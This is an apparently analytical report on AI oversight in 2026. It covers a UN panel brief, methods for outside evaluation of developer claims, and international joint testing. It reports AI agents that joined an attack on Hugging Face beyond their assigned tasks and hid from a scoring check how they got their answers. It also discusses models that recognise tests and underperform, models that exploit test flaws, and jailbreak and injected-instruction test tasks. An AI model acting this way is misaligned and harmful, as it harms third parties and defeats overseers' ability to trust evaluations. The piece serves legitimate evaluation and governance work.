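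Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post that treats the case as misalignment, describes almost the same mechanism, in which the agents pursued success at their task in ways their developers did not intend. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what to call them and whom to hold responsible. "Misalignment" seems a fair word, because METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. But Tucker and colleagues reasonably object that the word draws attention to the software and away from the company. The Panel partly concedes this in a note on its language, which attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".

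They also object that the Panel reads too much into what the agents wrote. They argue that an agent's written reasoning only reflects which text is plausible given its training and input, so nobody should infer intentions from it. This objection affects the stronger statement that agents can "knowingly" violate instructions, but not the finding that the agents broke into Hugging Face, which is true whatever the text means. METR's evidence suggests that the text is at least informative about behaviour. The agents put great effort into disguising how they had obtained their answers, and they wrote that the scoring program would check this. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built any such check. The disguise would therefore make little sense from the design of the test alone, but the written reasoning explains it. That does not settle whether the agents had anything like a human intention.

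The disagreement matters most for the choice of remedy. The Panel describes civil liability as an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs of unsafe activity. It adds that liability raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to cover. Tucker and colleagues reply that corporate misbehaviour is enough reason to act, without relying on disputed claims about catastrophe. They are probably right about this incident, since the company that ran the agents and the company the agents attacked are both known. Liability would help less with a loss too large for any company to pay.

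Their complaint about the choice of case is also reasonable, because a single dramatic incident cannot show how often agents behave like this. Bengio says it was not an isolated observation, and Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, told Scientific American that "this is going to happen more and more". But neither gives a rate, and nobody outside the companies has the data to calculate one.

### How people received the brief

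At an event in New York on the day of the release, Panel members warned against alarmist language, according to *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. A journalist asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" before the decade was out. Joelle Barral, a Panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people describe AI risk either as the end of everything or as something that hardly matters. Bengio wanted the public to distinguish what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and warned that "someone else can also shout very loudly".

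This was good advice, but the Panel's own press release made it harder to follow. Several news outlets prominently repeated its striking word "unravelling". Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* went further and reported that "the UN has called for a comprehensive review of the technology". The Panel had made no recommendations, and the UN's member states had not voted on the brief. The article also states that AI safety must no longer be treated as merely a matter of corporate governance, whereas the Panel had suggested only that it "may be becoming" a matter of collective security as well.

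dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* similarly overstated the Secretary-General's response, calling it "a strong statement of support for the panel's brief". Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes António Guterres welcoming the brief's release and encouraging outside experts, including those at AI companies and safety institutes, to engage with the Panel. He did not say that the brief's findings were correct. In the same post he welcomed a call by leaders of 22 countries for control of frontier models, so readers could easily mistake the scientific brief and the political call for parts of one campaign.

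Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Barral's employer also competes with OpenAI. These connections are a reason to examine the brief's judgements more closely, especially its choice of case and emphasis. They cast less doubt on the basic facts, which readers can compare with METR's public report.

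### Working quickly without powers of investigation

The Panel published its brief two months after OpenAI confirmed its role and less than four weeks after METR's report. That is very fast for a UN body, so world leaders had the brief during the General Assembly's busiest week. The Panel could move this quickly because others had already investigated the incident. It issued the text as an "advance unedited version" and plans to post updates, which is sensible because the account may still change.

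METR's experience shows that a body working only from published documents loses the chance to request missing data and correct its misreadings. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, it invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The investigators had also thought that a recurring word in the messages referred to a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The Panel could not have corrected such a mistake from New York, and METR could do so only because OpenAI chose to invite its staff back.

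Other public authorities had more leverage than the Panel. A group of US state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, and a subcommittee of the House of Representatives requested a briefing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The institute also notes that METR's review was never a full investigation of root causes. The Panel cannot order a company to keep its logs or commission an investigation that the company must accept. It reviewed practices from aviation and nuclear power as options for governments, but investigators in those fields can usually demand evidence, while the Panel has to request it.

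In November, Guterres told the Security Council that the Panel "gives all countries the same evidence to work from", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This helps governments with no AI experts of their own, which would otherwise have had to choose between OpenAI's account and the newspapers. An international body is also well placed to compare incidents, since the Panel notes that no single company or country sees enough of them to identify every pattern. But it can compare only the incidents it hears about. 80,000 Hours reports that two other AI developers disclosed their own incidents after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and the Panel has no way to find out whether others stayed silent.

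## How can an outside evaluator check a developer's claim?

To check a developer's claim, an outside evaluator has to see some of the evidence behind it, and how much depends on the claim. An evaluator can check some claims with only a file and a computer, but others take months of work inside the company, and even then two competent teams may disagree.

### What kind of claim is it?

The easiest claim to check is a mathematical proof that a computer can read. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture that any method for solving a logic problem called 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The refutation came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts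 in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anyone with the Lean file can run the checker without having access to the model or trusting OpenAI, and the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one announced, but they only need to read the definitions and the final statement, not the whole argument.

Anthropic posted its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Lean cannot confirm who found the algorithm, because the proof would be just as valid if a mathematician had written half of it. To check that claim, an outsider would need Anthropic's records of how the model worked.

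Checking a benchmark score takes more work, because the evaluator has to run the model on questions whose answers the model cannot have memorised. Rerunning the developer's test on questions the model has already seen may only reproduce the developer's score.

The hardest claims to check are that a system lacks a dangerous ability or is safe to release. An evaluator can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed once, but even a hundred failures may only mean that the evaluator gave it poor instructions or too little time. Developers have this problem too. According to Bengio and colleagues, several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

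Such claims also depend on judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had shared a private version of its report and much other internal data, so METR's view did not simply reflect a lack of evidence. A minister told only that an outside evaluator agreed the risk was low would miss the more worrying finding.

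The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment can confirm a developer's evaluations or claims, add an independent method, and supplement the developer's expertise. An evaluator who repeats the developer's own test can catch a wrong number, but will also repeat any flaw in the test. Finding such a flaw usually takes a different test, such as the one Sequitur Research ran in biology.

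### What each level of access allows

People in the field commonly distinguish black-box access, access to a model's internals, and staff-like access.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, as a customer does | That the model can do something, and how often it succeeds in the version on offer | Whether a failure comes from lack of ability, a refusal or a filter |
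| Internals | Some or all of the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its internal activity, its raw written reasoning and earlier versions | Whether further training brings out more ability, and whether the model's reasoning mentions the test | Whether the company released this version, and what it did with its own results |
| Staff-like | Internal documents, training records and systems, and conversations with employees | Whether the company reported all its tests and keeps its safety commitments | Whatever nobody at the company recorded, noticed or chose to mention |

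Real arrangements often fall between these levels. SecureBio, for instance, had more access to GPT-6 Astra than a customer gets, but much less than it would have had with the weights. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams use their own methods to test early versions of its models.

Black-box access is quite effective for refuting a claim that a risk is absent. Anyone who gets dangerous help from a model through an ordinary account has disproved the claim that its safeguards prevent this, without needing the company's cooperation. Supporting such a claim takes much more. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that access to weights and hosting infrastructure is particularly important for risks that black-box tests cannot reveal. Draft EU rules would let regulators demand such access.

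Deeper access can also prevent false alarms. A model may get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, as interim versions of Astra did in OpenAI's protein-binding test. An evaluator who sees only the score would overestimate the model's ability. Reading the model's reasoning gives the evaluator a chance to notice the exploit.

Access like an employee's lets evaluators study the company as well as the model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Without similar access, an outsider can hardly tell whether a company's published scores cover all the runs or only the favourable ones.

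### What Anthropic and OpenAI have granted

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Amodei and then Altman promised to go further and give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

Control over publication soon became an issue. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both still sought strict control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it was not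 seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the details. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld text.

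Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators. METR is in the third, which receives the most information. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information than those in the first and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

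A separate METR project shows how much redactions can matter even when access is good. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR used data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

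Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable argument here, because the evidence itself describes how to speed up AI. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR does not sell the models, but it falls well short of letting readers check the evidence. How serious the problem is also depends on the subject. In the earlier study of four companies, METR found that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

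OpenAI's programme is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
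- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first three are claims of absence, which are the hardest kind to check. The third will probably attract the most attention, because California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and counts 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

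METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares this arrangement to contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions an outside evaluator works under. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour work. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and can read the models' raw reasoning and many past transcripts. Transluce states that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish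 what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI may request redactions to the published report, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of a technical report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a damaging remark that Apollo cannot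 verify on its own. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi adds that OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information during outside work on safety, may make other employees reluctant to talk.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Much of the work looks valuable, and Transluce and OpenAI already plan a broader second assessment in early 2027. But thezvi seems right that none of the four projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the question that staff-like access is best suited to answer.

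Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Its partnership with Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses deploy AI, does not fit this standard well. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and an evaluator with that much money at stake in the relationship has a reason to avoid conflict.

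### How to run the test

Government institutes have begun to agree on good practice for outside evaluators. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, in July 2026. Evaluators still debate what information to share and how much to standardise their reports, according to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. They disagree less about the basic order of work.

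Suppose a developer claims that its model repairs 90% of the security flaws in a certain kind of software, and that the model cannot break into a well-defended network on its own.

1. *State the claim precisely.* The evaluator writes down which software and flaws the claim covers, what counts as a repair, and which result would count against it. Doing this first prevents either side from moving the target later. When resources are short, France's evaluation institute recommends starting with the decision that the result will inform, according to the UK AI Security Institute.
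2. *Fix the exact model version and tools.* A company can update a model without changing its name, and the same model does better with a code editor, more time or five attempts instead of one. The evaluator records all of this, and whether the safeguards were on. With access to the weights, the evaluator can also compute a digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with the released model.
3. *Choose private tasks.* The flaws should be ones that nobody has published, so that the model cannot have memorised the repairs. They should also be typical of the claim, because an unusually hard or easy selection changes the score by itself.
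4. *Make a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability.* Evaluators call this elicitation. They vary the instructions, supply better tools, allow more computing time and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks. It matters most for the break-in claim, since an attacker with a year to spare will try harder than an evaluator with two weeks.
5. *Repeat the runs.* A model may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, so a single run can mislead in either direction.
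6. *Report the uncertainty.* A score needs a range around it, together with an account of failed runs and faults in the setup.
7. *Have a second team replicate the result.* The second team should use its own judgement about elicitation, and preferably some tasks of its own.

The third and seventh steps conflict, because other evaluators need a test's details to replicate it, while private tasks must stay secret. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much transparency as possible, so that readers can judge a test's quality and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. It makes an exception for details such as datasets on weapons or hacking, because publishing them could help attackers and spoil the test. An evaluator can still share those details with a second team in confidence. The bigger obstacle is that the second team needs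 the same access as the first, and the developer currently decides who gets it.

### Two worked results

Suppose the evaluator tests the repair claim with 100 tasks and the model solves 80. This is less than the claimed 90%, but luck could explain a small gap. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for success rates, includes every rate p for which the observed success rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of tasks.

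For 80 successes in 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%. The claimed 90% lies outside that interval, so the claim fails on those tasks. If the true rate were 90%, the standard error would be 3 percentage points, and a score of 80% would fall more than three standard errors short.

The developer might reply that its own tasks were different, which is why the first step matters. The developer's 90% figure is also uncertain if it came from only 100 tasks. The difference between 90 of 100 and 80 of 100 is only just statistically significant.

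Suppose an evaluator tests the break-in claim and the model fails all 60 independent attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. A model with that rate would fail 60 times in a row with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. Even a 5% rate matters if an attacker can keep trying, because 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success.

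Both calculations assume that each task provides new information. Suppose instead that the 100 repair tasks are really 20 flaws in five slightly different versions each, and that the model always solves all five versions or none. The evaluator then has only 20 results, and 16 successes in 20 give an interval from about 58% to 92%, which still includes the developer's 90%. The 60 break-in attempts might also be five tries at each of 12 networks. If tries at the same network always succeed or fail together, zero successes are consistent with a true rate of up to about 22%.

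Real tasks usually fall between full independence and exact copies. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each task and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five versions of each task and a ρ of 0.5, 100 tasks count as about 33 independent ones, and the interval just reaches 90%. Repeat runs therefore help show how reliably a model does one task, but they are a poor substitute for new tasks.

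An interval also doesn't account for errors left out of its calculation. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave a wider range, from 1.3 to 3, for its overall conclusion about the pace of improvement. It also warned that the benchmarks might exaggerate the real improvement because they measure tasks that are easy to verify.

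### Where tests mislead

Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is. One warning sign is a much higher score on old public questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. Private questions can leak too, because an evaluator who sends them to a company's servers must trust the company not to keep a copy. Embedded assessors face a version of this problem. Transluce's staff, for example, will bring some of their own tests to OpenAI but will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. An evaluator can limit the damage by retiring tasks after a few uses, but this makes good testing expensive.

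Tests that have become too easy cause a different problem for safety claims. Evaluators can use a simple test as a filter, since a model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone make one. Once models pass, the test no longer provides evidence that they are safe, but it does not show that they are dangerous either, because making a weapon takes much more than textbook knowledge. The evaluator then has to build a harder, more realistic test, and until it is ready, it may be that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous.

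Models may also recognise a test and underperform. This weakens a low score much more than a high one, because a model that succeeds on a fair task must have the ability, but one that fails may be holding back. The 5% limit for zero successes in 60 attempts assumes that the model tries as hard in the test as it would elsewhere. If it does not, 3,000 failures are no better evidence than 60 that the model lacks the ability. A careful evaluator therefore reports that it found no sign of the ability, and that this result assumes the model was trying. Access to the model's internals and raw reasoning can make that assumption more or less believable, but an evaluator with only black-box access has to take it largely on trust.

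Finally, customers use a system that combines the model with the developer's instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, tools, and monitoring. A good filter may prevent most of the harm that a model with dangerous knowledge could do, while a model that seemed harmless in a chat window may do a lot of harm once it can run code on the internet. The evaluator should test the model without safeguards to learn what a thief or a determined attacker could get from it. The evaluator should also test the complete system to learn what ordinary users can get, and repeat that test whenever the developer changes a filter or adds a tool.

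The system may also contain many copies of the model. A test of a single agent would have underestimated the group that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were also not a publicly released product, so an evaluator who waits for the public release would miss such a danger. Under the terms of its pilot, Transluce could not publish its results on an internal-only model even if it found a danger of this kind.

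## What have international tests and ratings of AI systems found?

Government institutes began testing AI models together in October 2024, in exercises all run through the Network. They mainly wanted to learn whether teams in different countries would get the same result from the same model. In the first exercise, the teams' results differed.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Languages | Content |
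|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge |
| Multilingual, early 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Harmful requests |
| Agents, July 2025 | The same nine | Four, all unnamed | 9, for the fraud and data-leak tasks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive data, hacking |

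### The 2024 pilot

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network's earlier name), describes how three institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta. The institutes knew that two of their three public tests were probably too easy for the model, but they used them anyway because they wanted to study the testing process.

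In one test, all three teams gave the model school mathematics problems, showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to limits on output length and to how each team's software extracted the final answer. After they fixed these problems, the same model scored 96.2% in Singapore's test.

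Scores on the reading test differed because the teams gave the model different instructions, not because any team made a mistake. The test includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The British team's score was 73.3, Singapore's was 77.5 and the American team's was 82.7. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave basic ones. The American score is the better guide to what a skilled user could get out of the model, and the British score is probably closer to casual use. A gap of nine points could easily put the same model on either side of a capability threshold, so a government would need to know which kind of use a score reflects.

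Only the American team ran the third test, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the team had given it worked examples only in English, which may have hurt its performance in the other languages. The institutes concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

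Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The members translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). A third model classified each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. Speakers of each language then checked the classifications, and the human judgement counted when the two differed.

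On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, by at most 10 to 15 percentage points. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

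The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, it passed a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named stranger's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what the sample would need. The AI judge passed this reply, but the human annotator failed it. These error rates are larger than the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to detect, so a test that relied on the AI judge alone could have missed it.

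Vij and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses such as using a single run per language for the main results and having few annotators, but they do not mention an apparent mismatch between one model's name and its size. They say both models have 20 to 30 billion parameters, which fits Gemma 2, but the open version of Mistral Large has about 123 billion. Either the name or the size is probably wrong, and a team repeating the test would need to know which.

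### Why translating an English test is not enough

The Panel addressed language in its second thematic brief, on AI capacity-building, in November 2026. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports its main argument, that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. They can use existing systems, adapt open models to local needs, or build their own, often for narrow tasks. But they still have to find out whether a system works for their own population. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, says the Panel found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. The Panel also repeated its earlier warning about weaker safety in some low-resource languages, and pointed to test sets made with native speakers as a way for countries to check this themselves. Boechat's *UN Panel Urges Global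 South Countries to build AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Panel advises testing systems in local languages and dialects before public services use them.

The second joint exercise showed that a translated test can miss differences in language, law and social norms. Canada's institute handled Cantonese and found that machine translation repeatedly produced Mandarin and simplified characters. It judged the replies by Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, under which some prompts no longer tested misuse. Scorers also needed local knowledge to interpret the replies. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would seem impolite, so a scorer who looked only for the equivalent of "I cannot help" would miscount refusals.

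Some failures do not appear in English, so an English test would not have revealed that one model could barely hold a conversation in Telugu. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was a certain person's biological parent, the model invented a film career for him, then switched to English and placed the actress Reese Witherspoon in Reykjavik.

Using the same test settings for every language can still put some languages at a disadvantage. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and Tech Policy Press notes that low-resource languages need more tokens to express the same content. A token limit like the one that affected the pilot's mathematics scores would therefore tend to cut off a Telugu answer sooner than an English one.

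Good local tests cost money, but a country can reuse them on every new model as long as the questions stay private. This fits the Panel's finding that, of all investments in AI capacity, data and its governance have the highest reuse value but currently attract the least money.

### AI agents

The third exercise tested agents, and the Network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands.

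Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks. Two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. A third group left out information the agent needed, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a message. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation.

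Human annotators passed 46% of the larger model's attempts on average and 23% of the smaller one's. Not every failure involved harm, because an agent also failed a harmless task if it refused the task or could not use the tools. Such execution failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. No language was consistently the safest. With only 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

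Several faults came from the test itself. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept GitHub's usual search commands. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. The two AI judges did worse than in the multilingual exercise. One disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. In one task, they classified a transfer of money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

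The United Kingdom led the hacking strand. Its institute, Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 puzzles, each of which requires the agent to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Under standard instructions, the models succeeded in about 68% and 57% of attempts on the 79 easier puzzles. On the 40 harder ones, they succeeded in about 10% and 8%. The teams varied the instructions, the tools, the randomness of the output and the token budget. Most of these changes made little difference to the success rate, including doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens. This is more encouraging than the pilot because it suggests that careful teams can get stable results even if they don't agree on every setting.

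The test environment was less reliable. Seah and colleagues searched the transcripts of the easier set for signs of technical faults, such as missing files and lost connections, and found them in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The agents could still have solved most of the affected puzzles another way, so the faults do not explain every failure. But they make a model look less capable than it is, and when a test supports a safety claim, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

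Giving the models ten attempts at each puzzle was also worthwhile, because on the easier set each model solved about half of the puzzles in some attempts but not in others. But going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty further.

### What the Network has standardised

In 2026, the Network has mainly published guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that teams comparing models should always score answers in the same way, but may need to give different models different instructions to see each one's best performance. This distinction would have helped in the pilot. By that standard, the gap in the mathematics scores was a fault, while the gap in the reading scores came from a legitimate choice that the teams had to report.

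The guidance also tells evaluators to:

- record which company hosts the model, as well as its version and settings, because the same model can perform differently on different hosts
- keep full logs from both the model and any AI judge
- check the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample
- divide the questions into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for refining the instructions and 20–30% for the final score.

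The last rule stops a team from refining its instructions on the same questions it uses for its reported score. In a small test, it also makes that score less precise. If only 25 of 100 questions remain for the final score, a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 91%. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and having enough questions in each group matters more.

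The guidance is voluntary and covers only automatically scored tests of models. It excludes tests of safeguards and of agents, the subjects of the second and third exercises. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. That seems the right priority, because many of the faults in the third exercise came from tools and test environments.

### The Network today

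The Network took its present name around the time of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The new name replaces "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science". The American institute had dropped "safety" from its name earlier that year, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

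The United States helped to lead the pilot but did not take part in the second or third exercise. The evidence is mixed on whether it has withdrawn from joint testing altogether. The hacking strand used CAISI's code for its harder set of puzzles, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. CAISI (2026) said in February that it would keep promoting American interests and rigorous measurement in the Network's discussions. In July, the Network still listed the United States among its ten members, alongside the nine participants in the later exercises. It is probably most accurate to say that the United States helps to shape the methods but has not publicly taken part in a joint test since 2024.

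The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gives the Network a modest role. It recognises that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible across regions. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. A shared format would make it easy to see whether two teams had used the same settings. But the Declaration does not put the Network in charge of the repository or give it a budget or right of access to models. Only four of the Network's ten members signed: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom.

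### The OECD's ratings

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in beta in June 2025, rate the state of the art in AI on nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. The ratings rely on expert judgement of existing evidence instead of new tests. Each scale has five levels, from abilities that AI mastered long ago to human-equivalent performance across the whole domain.

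More than 50 experts contributed over five years, drawing on benchmarks and competitions and using their own judgement where good tests did not exist. They rated AI systems as of November 2024 at level 3 on four scales (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and at level 2 on the other five. These ratings are much easier for an education or labour ministry to use than a list of benchmark scores, because they compare AI with abilities that people need at work.

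The scales can also roughly place a single system. GPT-6 Astra belongs at level 3 or higher for language, since the weaker chatbots of 2024 had already reached level 3. To justify level 4, raters would have to show that it has overcome the weaknesses that kept those chatbots at level 3, such as a tendency to invent facts. They would also have to decide which languages count. The joint exercises tested much older models, so Astra may well be fluent in Telugu, but a government in Hyderabad could not tell whether it is from a single score for "language".

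The ratings were seven months old when they came out, and by December 2026 they were more than two years old. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose more than fivefold in less time than that. Broad levels change more slowly than scores, so they are steadier for planning, but a system can improve a great deal without changing level. Ratings like these probably need a yearly update, and anyone who quotes one should give its date.

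### What other countries add, and what they cost

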